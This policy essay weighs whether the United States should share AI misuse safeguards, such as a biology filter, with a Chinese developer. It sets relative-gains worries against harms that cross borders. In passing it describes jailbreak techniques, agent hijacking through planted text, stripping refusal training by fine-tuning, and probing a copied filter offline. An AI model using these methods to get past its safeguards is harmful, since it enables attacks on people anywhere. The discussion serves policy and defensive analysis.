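# Do the dangers of weak AI safeguards abroad justify sharing safeguards with a rival state?

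## Misuse safeguards, relative gains and the dispute over sharing

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop an AI model from helping a user do serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Some developers build much better safeguards than others. Because people can use a model from almost anywhere, a poorly guarded model from one country can help someone attack people in another. Experts disagree about whether a state with good safeguards should therefore share them with a rival, since states that compete over AI usually keep their techniques from each other. The main example is the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The United States has the better safeguards and must decide whether to share them, so it is the sharing state, and China is the rival.

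Two models from June 2026 show what the decision would involve. On June 9 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which outperforms experts at some very difficult biological work. Anthropic added a filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous biology and passes such requests to another model with weaker biological skills. At first the filter blocked almost every biology question, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still blocks work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

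A week after Fable 5, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. This raises the question of whether anyone should give Z.ai Anthropic's filter.

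Anthropic's researchers have already published the general method, most recently in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), so a handover would mostly consist of the trained filter, the detailed rules on what to block, and the filter's training examples. Anthropic also could not decide alone whether to share them. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality and suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and by June 30 it had lifted the controls on both models. The controls covered models rather than filters, but the government could presumably try to restrict the export of filters too.

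Z.ai would also have to want the filter. Chinese developers already have some safeguards, so the gap between the two countries is one of degree, and it changes over time. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing its next version, GLM 5.3, in stages. Moonshot, a competitor, reduced the cyber abilities of its latest model, and Alibaba added new safeguards and kept its most powerful version off the download sites.

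### Four kinds of safeguard

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers train the model on example requests paired with the right responses, some of which are refusals, or they have people or other AI systems compare answers and then reward the model for the better one. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. The training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, but the dangerous knowledge remains in them. Because the model can still produce what it has learned to withhold, users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. Some jailbreaks disguise the request or break it into innocent-looking steps, while others bury it in a very long text.

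A misuse filter is a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such filters, and Fable 5 has one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists several ways to build a filter. The simplest is to ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful. A developer can also train a model for the job, or use a probe, a very small program that reads the main model's internal computations while it works on an answer. Every filter blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones. Anthropic sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and accepts that this annoys legitimate users.

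Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes dangerous material from the training text before training starts, so that the model never learns it well. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a data-filtering system for biological threats that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the work, contrasts data filtering with refusal training and with filters on the finished model, which suppress knowledge the model already has. But much of the dangerous material also has good uses, since papers on pathogens that might help an attacker also help a model assist with vaccines. A user can also restore the missing material by pasting it into a prompt or training the model further.

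Account monitoring tracks users' activity over time. Someone who splits a weapons project into many harmless-looking questions, or spreads it over several accounts, may get past a filter that checks one exchange at a time. A developer that keeps records can look for the pattern afterwards, close the accounts and, in severe cases, call the police. Some developers combine monitoring with identity checks, so that a verified vaccine researcher can have looser safeguards than an anonymous user.

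Developers usually stack these measures because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this "defence-in-depth".

All four kinds protect the people an attacker might hurt, who may live anywhere and may never have used the model. A misuse safeguard does little for ordinary paying customers and occasionally refuses their requests wrongly. Customers do have a reason to pay for protection against agent hijacking, because they are the victims. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants text that makes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) work against its own user. The text might be in an email or a calendar entry.

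### Inside the model and around it

Refusal training and data filtering are model-level safeguards, which shape the model's weights and go wherever the weights go. Misuse filters and account monitoring are system-level safeguards, which are part of the service around the model, so whoever runs the service can remove them without changing the model. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer networks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company repeated this arrangement for the next version in September.

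The distinction matters most when a developer chooses how to release a model. The developer of a closed (or closed-weight) model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through the developer's website or software connection. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models as CAISI does, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard when someone finds a hole in it, and withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, the institute notes, the developer permanently loses these options because copies exist on private machines that nobody can monitor.

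A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the new owner can remove it with further training, sometimes using only a few dozen examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so researchers have studied this method for open-weight models in particular.

Openness also benefits users, who can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and outside researchers, who can study it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes the dispute over open models as largely about control, with leading American companies keeping their strongest models closed and Chinese developers favouring release.

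Z.ai could run the filter from the opening case on its own service, where it would screen whatever customers typed. Other companies that host GLM-5.2 could install it too. But anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the filter.

### Relative gains and externalities

The reluctance to share has a long history in the study of international politics, and it depends on the distinction between absolute and relative gains. An absolute gain is what a party gains in itself. A family that insulates its roof saves money on heating, and saves the same amount whatever the neighbours do. A relative gain is what a party gains compared with a competitor. Suppose two taxi firms in one town set up a joint booking system that earns one firm an extra $10,000 a year and the other an extra $30,000. Both have made an absolute gain, but the second has also made a relative gain. It can now afford to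 cut its fares, and the first may come to regret the agreement.

The modern form of the relative-gains objection comes from *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, an article by the political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988). Grieco disagreed with scholars who thought international institutions could get states to cooperate even though no authority stands above them. He argued that without such an authority, states watch their relative position, because a partner that grows stronger today may be a threat tomorrow. In a passage quoted by the international relations scholar Lieshout, he concluded that a state may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it greatly if it expects its partner to benefit more.

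Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, apply the same worry to AI. A leading state may refuse to cooperate on safety because the work could improve its rival's AI relative to its own. The worry seems reasonable because some safety techniques also make models perform better. Their example is training a model on human judgements of its answers, which is also a standard method of refusal training.

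The other side of the dispute appeals to the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the activity that caused it. A misuse externality is harm from the misuse of a model that falls on people other than its developer and its paying users. If someone used a Chinese model to prepare an attack on Chicago, the victims would have had no say in how carefully the developer guarded it. The developer would bear only a small part of the damage, so it has reason to spend less on prevention than the victims would like. The victims could also be Chinese, or third parties in countries that are neither the sharing state nor the rival.

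The two ideas support opposite decisions about sharing the same filter. The United States loses ground to a competitor if the filter makes Z.ai's products more attractive, but it is safer if the filter stops an attack on Americans, and making China safer too does not reduce that benefit.

### Who might misuse a model

How much a shared filter could improve safety depends on whether the attacker is a private criminal or terrorist, a third state, or the rival state itself.

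Misuse safeguards are best suited to stopping private attackers. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success, because the weapons are so hard to make and handle. A capable model could make up for some of the missing skill. The extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone, beyond what they could get from other sources, is usually called uplift, and safeguards exist to keep it small. They work best against people without expertise, who may not know how to strip the protections from a model or recognise a wrong answer.

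Research on biological attacks supports treating these people separately from states. In August 2026 the think tank RAND published a study of attacks at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. Its six profiles of attackers range from a poorly resourced individual to a state almost equal to the United States in AI and biology. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the study's conclusion that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but state programmes are hard to block and governments mostly have to deter them. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, adds that the study's proposals include public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since attackers can expect to gain less when the target can cope with an attack.

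Third states fall somewhere in between. A government with a weapons programme but no leading AI company might well turn to a foreign model. If it uses a closed model, a filter may block its scientists and account monitoring may expose them, although Anthropic warns that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If it downloads an open-weight model, it probably has engineers who can remove the refusal training. Shared safeguards would slow some third states but make little difference to others.

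Misuse safeguards do little against the rival state itself, because a state can switch off its own. Beijing could ask a Chinese developer for a version without the filter, much as Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to its trusted partners, or it could run a downloaded copy. An American handover of safeguards would not prevent either. Anthropic's filter does hinder a Chinese weapons scientist who tries to use Fable 5, but giving Z.ai a copy of the filter would add no obstacle and might even help the scientist bypass the original. Fear of a Chinese state weapons programme is therefore a poor reason for sharing. The case for sharing has to rest on the threat from private attackers and, to a lesser extent, third states.

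### Three positions

Opponents of sharing safeguards say that it strengthens the rival's AI, and some add that it could make the rival less careful. For example, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises the worry that better "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organisations drive faster.

Supporters of sharing say misuse safeguards are an exception to the usual rule, because the harm they prevent could fall on the sharing state's own people and may outweigh the rival's gains.

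Those who favour other remedies say that a state can protect its people without the rival's help. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, proposes testing foreign models and restricting the ones that fail. Others suggest checking orders for synthetic DNA. People can hold this view whether they support or oppose sharing safeguards, since a government can check DNA orders either way.

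## The case that sharing strengthens a rival's products

Opponents of sharing safeguards can accept that a poorly guarded Chinese model might hurt Americans. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. He grants that a terrorist who used AI to build a biological weapon could bring catastrophe to both countries, and that addressing the danger will require cooperation in the long run. But he argues that the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology, because it worries far more about trailing American AI, by his estimate by about eight months, than about terrorists. He recalls that when the two governments held talks on AI in 2024, Washington sent technical experts to explain the risks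 both countries faced, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips.

If the gap narrows, McGuire expects China to become better able to threaten the United States with AI, and Chinese companies to take more of the money the world spends on it. He concludes that the two countries should not help each other develop advanced models, just as the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes. (The United States did share the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which resembles a misuse safeguard more than it resembles a weapon.)

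Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes a softer position, which matters because Anthropic owns the filter that Z.ai lacks. The company supports talking to Chinese experts about safety but thinks these talks go best when the United States is far ahead. It also warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with fewer precautions. This warning gives the relative-gains objection its most persuasive form. If a close race makes companies less careful, then help that brings the rival closer could make the world more dangerous, even when the help concerns safety.

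Yet McGuire and Anthropic both attribute the American lead mainly to chips. McGuire calls computing power the most critical input and thinks tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. If chips matter that much, a filter that blocks questions about viruses can hardly change who is ahead, and running it would use some of the computing power that Chinese companies are short of.

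McGuire's doubts about Beijing's good faith are harder to answer. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software, a better-than-even chance of progress. Kimmel also asked six people involved in unofficial talks, who were more hopeful. When Kimmel ranked the topics by feasibility and importance combined, those near the top included biological and chemical threats, biosecurity controls on models and the risks from non-state actors. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the results suggest that people who generally distrust Beijing may still regard misuse as one of the better subjects to raise.

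### When safety work also improves the model

The technical side of the objection is that many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable, as RAND explained in its January 2025 commentary that warned about "seatbelts and brakes".

The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to teach models to refuse some requests. A separate model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer rewards the main model for answers that this predictor scores highly. This method works for whatever people prefer. They may want the model to refuse a question about nerve gas but write clear, correct code for a programming question, so the same method makes the model both safer and more useful. Guest and Williams (2024) had raised the same problem the year before in *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to what American and Chinese experts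 can safely discuss in unofficial meetings.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) replies that what matters is how much a technique improves safety relative to capability. If it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The numbers are invented, but the comparison is sensible for refusal training. Researchers published the general method in 2017, and Chinese developers already use it. An American company's contribution would mostly be a collection of dangerous requests with judgements about which ones to refuse, and these teach a model when to decline rather than how to reason. A fuller recipe would help a rival more, particularly if it explained how to stop a model from refusing harmless questions, since customers would notice that improvement.

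RAND's next example is a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The test consists of tasks and a way of scoring them, so a developer who wanted a model to be better at hacking could use it as training material, letting the model attempt the tasks many times and rewarding each success. The example matters for misuse because developers need tests of dangerous abilities to decide how strong their safeguards should be. Sheehan concedes that it can be hard to separate testing for an ability from building it, and suggests that experts keep to general approaches to testing if the details seem too risky.

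Another way to avoid this risk is to share tests of the safeguard instead of tests of the model. To check whether a filter works, a developer needs a list of harmful requests but not the correct answers to them. Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperating to evaluate systems that monitor and control AI does not seem to carry the same risks as cooperating to evaluate the models themselves.

RAND also worries about discoveries with unforeseen uses. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, largely hoping to show that it is safe. In a few cases, their findings have inspired new designs that need less computing power. Guest and Williams point to Hyena, a design that helps models handle longer texts and seems to draw partly on interpretability work. These designs are no safer than the old ones, and they are especially valuable to Chinese developers, who struggle to get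 advanced chips. This is a good reason to be cautious about sharing safety research in general, but a much weaker reason to withhold a finished biology filter, which reveals little about how to build a better model.

The "seatbelts and brakes" argument concerns how safeguards change people's behaviour, rather than the knowledge a rival gains from them. RAND expects people to give more important work to AI they can control and rely on. A safer Chinese model would therefore be a stronger competitor. It might also end up in military systems while still unreliable enough to start a crisis or cause an accident that spread beyond China. American officials similarly feared that nuclear locks might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness because it could control them better.

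The argument applies more to research on reliability than to misuse safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not make a model better at guiding a drone, so it gives an army no new reason to trust the model. But a filter as good as Fable 5's might lead a Chinese company to offer the public a powerful model that it would otherwise have held back, and if the filter failed, more people would have access to something dangerous. For a company that releases its models anyway, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, a filter can only reduce the danger. The worry applies more to Alibaba, which has begun to keep its most powerful model off download sites.

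RAND anticipates the objection that Chinese researchers are highly skilled and will sooner or later make most of the same discoveries, so secrecy only delays them. It partly agrees but argues that a lead of a few months could still be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up. That argument has since grown stronger, because AI now helps train new models and Anthropic describes the present as a period of great acceleration.

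With misuse safeguards, however, the delay also harms the side that imposes it, because the Chinese model stays on the market with weaker protection during those months and endangers Americans, among others. Sheehan adds that the United States may not always have the better safeguards. If a Chinese laboratory made the next breakthrough in AI safety, Americans would want to hear about it.

### Four risks, applied to three safeguards

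Bucknall and colleagues offer a more systematic way to judge the danger. They identify four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance the global frontier, so that the best models become more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks.
- It could advance the rival in particular and reduce the leader's advantage.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. Two countries that jointly studied how AI might attack their computer networks, for example, would have to tell each other about those networks.
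- It could give one side an opening to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They assess broad areas of research for these risks. They judge shared protocols and methods of verifying claims about AI systems to be the safest areas for cooperation, and evaluations and shared infrastructure to be somewhat riskier. They do not rate individual safeguards, but their categories suggest the following rough ratings for three things an American company might give to Z.ai.

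| Risk | Refusal-training recipe | Misuse filter | Biological test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the global frontier | Low, because leading developers know the method | Very low, because the main model stays the same | Low, though developers may train models to score well |
| Advancing the rival | Some, because the same steps can make a model more helpful | Very low for ability, possibly some for sales | Some, because scores show which changes improve a model's biology |
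| Exposing sensitive information | Some, because the example requests reveal what worries American experts | Moderate, because detailed rules reveal more | High, because the questions and answers contain specialist knowledge |
| Openings for harm | Some, because a developer could reverse the training | Moderate, because attackers could practise on a copy | Low for the questions alone, higher for joint tests of unreleased models |

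The filter adds almost nothing to the rival's abilities, and the main danger of sharing it is to the sharing state's own defences. Anthropic can watch anyone who attacks Fable 5's filter over the internet, and may close the account after a few suspicious attempts. An attacker with a copy of the filter on a private machine could test thousands of wordings unobserved and send Fable 5 only the one that worked. Anthropic could reduce this danger by training a separate filter for Z.ai, although two filters built from the same rules might miss some of the same attacks. Z.ai would also worry about an American filter processing everything its customers typed, and Chinese engineers would want to be sure that it contained no backdoor.

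The test set is the riskiest of the three to hand over. Its questions contain specialist knowledge, and a full set of testing instructions may include tricks for getting the best performance out of a model, because testers want to know the most it can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A secure computing environment that keeps the test questions private is a partial solution, and early trials suggest that this is possible.

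Guest and Williams describe another way sharing can leak information, this time about the sharing state's own AI. A developer that explains in detail how it checks a model for misuse may reveal how it built or trained the model. If a company suddenly starts testing for a particular danger, or adds a filter rule against it, outsiders may also guess that its unreleased models have become capable of it. The leak matters less for models already on sale, since a rival can buy access and see what they can do.

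Information also flows the other way. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials see safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This supports holding talks more than it supports handing over safeguards. Washington would learn little if Anthropic only sent Z.ai a file, but engineers who helped install the filter would probably learn a good deal about how Z.ai runs its service.

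None of this settles whether sharing is wise. Bucknall and colleagues expressly leave the specific benefits of cooperation to future work, and Guest and Williams do not try to say how a government should weigh the risk of leaks against a lower risk of accidents. Sharing a risky test set might be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm, and sharing a harmless filter would achieve nothing if nobody used it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on Bucknall and colleagues, is more confident about the benefits. It says that all countries and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety information even with competitors, including risk management standards and some risk evaluations. These are less sensitive than a trained filter or a full set of biological questions.

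### Trust as a selling point

A more specific version of McGuire's concern about market share is that hospitals, banks and government departments, which have to answer for their mistakes, may refuse to buy a model unless someone credible has checked it. In *Assuring Intelligence*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2026, Vinh Nguyen expects the market to divide. Chinese models would do well where buyers care most about price and regulation is light, while models that have passed independent checks would earn higher prices in health care, finance, critical infrastructure and government contracts in democracies. Beijing approves models before release, but Nguyen argues that this carries little weight with buyers in Europe and other allied countries.

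Several other writers see safety as commercially valuable. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) predicts that public trust in safety will help American AI spread and keep its competitive edge. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* recommends safety testing to persuade wary American businesses to use AI at all. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) presents trust as America's advantage over cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic notes that businesses have adopted China's open-weight models more slowly than the leading closed ones, but fears that cheap, good-enough models could still win much of the world market.

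These writers want the United States to make its own AI more trustworthy. An opponent of sharing can take that argument further and say that if trust is part of what American companies sell, giving Z.ai a filter gives away part of the product. With Anthropic's filter, Z.ai could expect to do better the next time CAISI tested how it handles biology questions. It could then show the result to a hospital or a ministry and charge less than its American competitors.

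The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a better filter would win contracts. According to Nguyen, foreign buyers doubt the body that certifies Chinese models, and a new filter would not make that certification more credible. Buyers also want to know that a model gives correct answers, keeps proper records and resists agent hijacking. A biology filter helps with none of this and might annoy a hospital by refusing its virologists' requests. The commercial objection is much stronger against sharing defences against agent hijacking, because these protect customers, who will pay for them. Refusal training falls in between, since the techniques behind it also affect how a model responds to ordinary users.

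### Filters as tools of censorship

Sharing safeguards could also harm Chinese citizens. A developer who replaces a filter's rules and training examples about pathogens with ones about protests can use the same training method to build a censorship tool. Refusal training can be repurposed too. RAND observes that training on human feedback can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology. Anthropic says the party already uses AI to censor speech and has helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent by exporting surveillance technology, so sharing could harm people in other countries too.

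The obvious reply is that China does not need American help with censorship. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, users asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, about human rights violations by the Chinese government. The model replied that everything the government did promoted harmony and served the people's interests. According to Sheehan's history of Chinese regulation, Beijing's early AI rules were meant to control information online. Regulators later used the same tools for some safety rules, including those that require labels on AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots.

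American help could still make censorship more precise. Anthropic retrained its filter to block fewer harmless biology questions. Censors would also like to avoid blocking harmless text, because these mistakes irritate people and draw attention to the censorship. The techniques for reducing such mistakes would be easier to adapt to censorship than the filter itself, which has learned to recognise only dangerous biology. Anthropic could therefore share the finished filter and withhold the training details, although it has already published the general method.

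Some people will object to helping a state that censors, even if the help makes no practical difference. Kimmel thinks the two countries will never agree about censorship, and advises Washington to develop countermeasures and promote American AI abroad while continuing to cooperate on shared dangers. The objection to helping a censor also applies to sharing data filtering methods, since a developer can remove accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre from its training data as easily as papers on pathogens. It doesn't apply to a biological test set, which carries other risks but is of no use to a censor.

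## The case that weak safeguards abroad endanger everyone

Withholding a safeguard has a cost too, and supporters of sharing argue that Americans pay part of it. Even RAND, which fears that safety work could strengthen China, accepts that the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever they come from. The supporters' argument runs as follows:

1. Capable AI models give uplift to people who want to do serious harm.
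2. People almost anywhere can use a model, whichever country it comes from.
3. The victims may also live anywhere.
4. The developer bears little of the harm, so it spends too little on safeguards.
5. Better safeguards would reduce the harm.
6. Therefore the sharing state protects its own people by sharing its safeguards.

The five premises are all empirical, although the claim about developers' spending also rests on economic reasoning.

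Uplift is the most disputed of them. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from the Brookings Institution, argues that AI can help unskilled people find the materials for a biological weapon and learn how to make it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Jack Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, a paper for the Pacific Forum, shares the worry but notes that specialised biological design tools apparently cannot yet produce pathogens dangerous on a large scale. In a reply to Chan, Qi Haotian adds that these tools become most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials are easy to get. The same model may therefore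 give much more uplift in one place than another.

It is much easier to show that people can reach foreign models. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face, the West's largest site for open models, come from Chinese companies, even though China bans the site. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use many models. By September 2026, Chinese models handled most of OpenRouter's traffic and about two-thirds of its traffic from the Global South.

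Few people dispute that infectious diseases and cyberattacks can cross borders. The premise is weaker for chemical weapons, which mostly hurt people near where they are released.

### Why a developer might spend too little

Suppose that a filter would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year, and that $3 million of this would otherwise fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost business. The filter costs $4 million a year to develop and keep up to date. Running it costs another $2 million, including the income from customers who leave because it refuses harmless requests. The developer would be spending $6 million to save itself $3 million, so it does without the filter, although the world as a whole would have been $94 million better off. (All these numbers are invented.)

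Competition makes matters worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that want stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to faster competitors. Some may also rely on their competitors to do the safety work, a kind of free-riding that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". He has an interest in the matter as Anthropic's chief executive, but his description applies to American companies as well as Chinese ones. How much of the harm a developer bears is an empirical question, and Z.ai may bear more than $3 million of a $100 million harm, since Beijing could punish a company whose model had helped kill people in China.

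The argument also assumes that the rival would use what it received. In the example, if Anthropic gave the filter away and kept it up to date, the developer would pay only the $2 million in running costs. It would save $3 million, so it would install the filter. But if running the filter cost $4 million, the developer would leave it switched off even if the filter itself were free. The Singapore Consensus gives some reason to doubt that a rival would use shared safeguards. Its contributors think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them.

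Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that what people can do with a model in a cyber or biological attack depends on its developer's safeguards and testing. Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) are less confident in safeguards. In their Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, they favor cooperation between the two countries on safeguards but concede that today's safeguards fail against sophisticated attacks and block too many legitimate requests.

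Even if all the premises are true, they only give the United States a reason to share, and it would still have to weigh that reason against what China gains.

### From a model to its victims

Imagine a small group in Europe that wants to start an epidemic. Its members have studied some biology but have never handled a dangerous pathogen. They download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its refusal training and ask it for help whenever they get stuck. Eventually they make a pathogen and release it in a city. Travellers carry the infection abroad before doctors recognise it, and within weeks it reaches a bus driver in Chicago and a market trader in Malawi. The bus driver lives near several large hospitals and will probably be among the first to get a vaccine if scientists develop one, while the trader may have neither advantage.

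Data filtering might have stopped this group, but a misuse filter could have done so only if its members had used Z.ai's own service.

The cyber route begins when a criminal gang pays for an account with a Chinese AI service. The gang runs hundreds of AI agents at once, which Chan regards as one of the main ways AI could strengthen attackers. The agents look for organisations whose software has a known weakness, break in and lock the files until the owner pays. A hospital in Ohio and one in Zambia use the same software, so the gang attacks both. The Ohio hospital can probably hire specialists and restore its records from backups, but the Zambian hospital may have to turn patients away for weeks.

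Shared safeguards could do more here, because the gang depends on the developer's service. A filter could block the agents' work, and the developer could close the gang's account. The filter would have to target cyberattacks, though, unlike Fable 5's biology filter.

The two routes also differ in who gets hurt. A contagious disease spreads to people the attackers never chose, including some in countries they may have wanted to spare. A criminal gang usually picks its targets, and if American hospitals become too hard to attack, it may turn to poorer countries.

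### Who makes the argument, and what they would share

The Brookings essays come from an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Chan argues that the two countries share an interest in preventing attacks by private groups, and warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. If Chan is right, American companies' spending on safeguards achieves less while an equally capable Chinese model remains poorly guarded. But giving safeguards to Z.ai would have a limited effect for the same reason, since attackers could move on to another poorly guarded model. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, therefore thinks an agreement between the two countries would not be enough, and wants it to lead to a wider one.

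Zheng also answers the relative-gains objection. The aim, Zheng argues, is to keep private groups from getting the most dangerous abilities without holding back either country's AI, so cooperation would hardly affect the balance of power. This is plausible for an agreement on what models should refuse to do, but less convincing for safety techniques that also make a model more useful.

Knight and Singer note that an attacker might live "in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". They argue that neither country gains from a race in which a model from either could cause a catastrophe anywhere. They also give an example of China raising its safety standards under outside pressure. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and after an international outcry Beijing brought its rules on gene editing closer to those abroad. This suggests that China will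 sometimes accept foreign ideas about safety, but Beijing wrote those rules itself, and nobody had to hand over any technology.

Loke and Casper focus on open-weight models, which make an agreement easier to check because researchers in either country can download a model and test whether it meets a shared standard. They expect that a serious incident would turn the public in both countries against open models, which both governments want to promote. Goldsmith makes a similar case about biology, arguing that the risks from open models threaten every state. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), calls misuse by private groups perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation and thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical.

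These authors broadly agree about the danger, but most of them stop well short of sharing safeguards:

| Author | What the two countries would exchange or agree | Would they share safeguard techniques? |
|---|---|---|
| Chan | Common rules on what models may answer, information about attackers, emergency contacts | No |
| Qi | Similar safety practices in both countries, limited technical exchanges | Possibly, on a small scale |
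| Zheng | Limits on the most dangerous uses, later extended through the United Nations | No |
| Knight and Singer | Good practice in testing, general approaches to filters and other external safeguards | Yes, in general terms |
| Loke and Casper | Concerns and good practice, later shared standards for open-weight models | Possibly, as good practice |
| Goldsmith | Intelligence on biological threats, standards for screening laboratory work | No |
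| Xiao | Lists of unacceptable cyber activities, experience with testing, emergency contacts | Only for labelling AI-made content |

None of them proposes giving a Chinese company a trained filter. Knight and Singer, who come closest, would let the two countries discuss content filters, limits on what AI agents may do and restrictions on use, because such discussions need not reveal how either side builds its models. Methods that require access to a model's inner workings would not be discussed. That would exclude probes, which read a model's internal computations.

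Two other documents go further in some respects. The Singapore Consensus includes among its research priorities shared filters that would keep weapons-related material out of the training data for new models. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the United States might want to publish its research on keeping AI under human control even if China published nothing in return. The think tank reasons that such techniques give nobody a lasting advantage, and that everyone would be safer if Chinese developers built them into their open-weight models. But it limits the proposal to that research, citing China's record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

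The same reasoning could apply to a biology filter, although sharing it privately would be safer than publishing it, because attackers could practise on a published filter.

The more cautious authors favour limited cooperation. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, support cooperation against "rogue" attackers but reject a simple rule that countries should compete on capabilities and share everything related to safety, because capabilities and safety are so closely connected. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, argues that joint research, incident reporting and attempts to break each other's safeguards could proceed without common laws.

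Whether talks are enough depends largely on why Chinese developers have weak safeguards. If Z.ai could build a good filter but sees no reason to pay for one, a common rule requiring filters would do more than giving it one. If it wants a good filter but lacks the expertise, the rule might lead only to a bad filter, and American help would be worth much more.

### People in third countries

The trader in Malawi had no say in Z.ai's decision to release its model or in an American decision not to share a better safeguard. Her life matters as much as the bus driver's. Most of the world's people live outside the United States and China, so counting only people in those two countries would leave out most of the possible victims.

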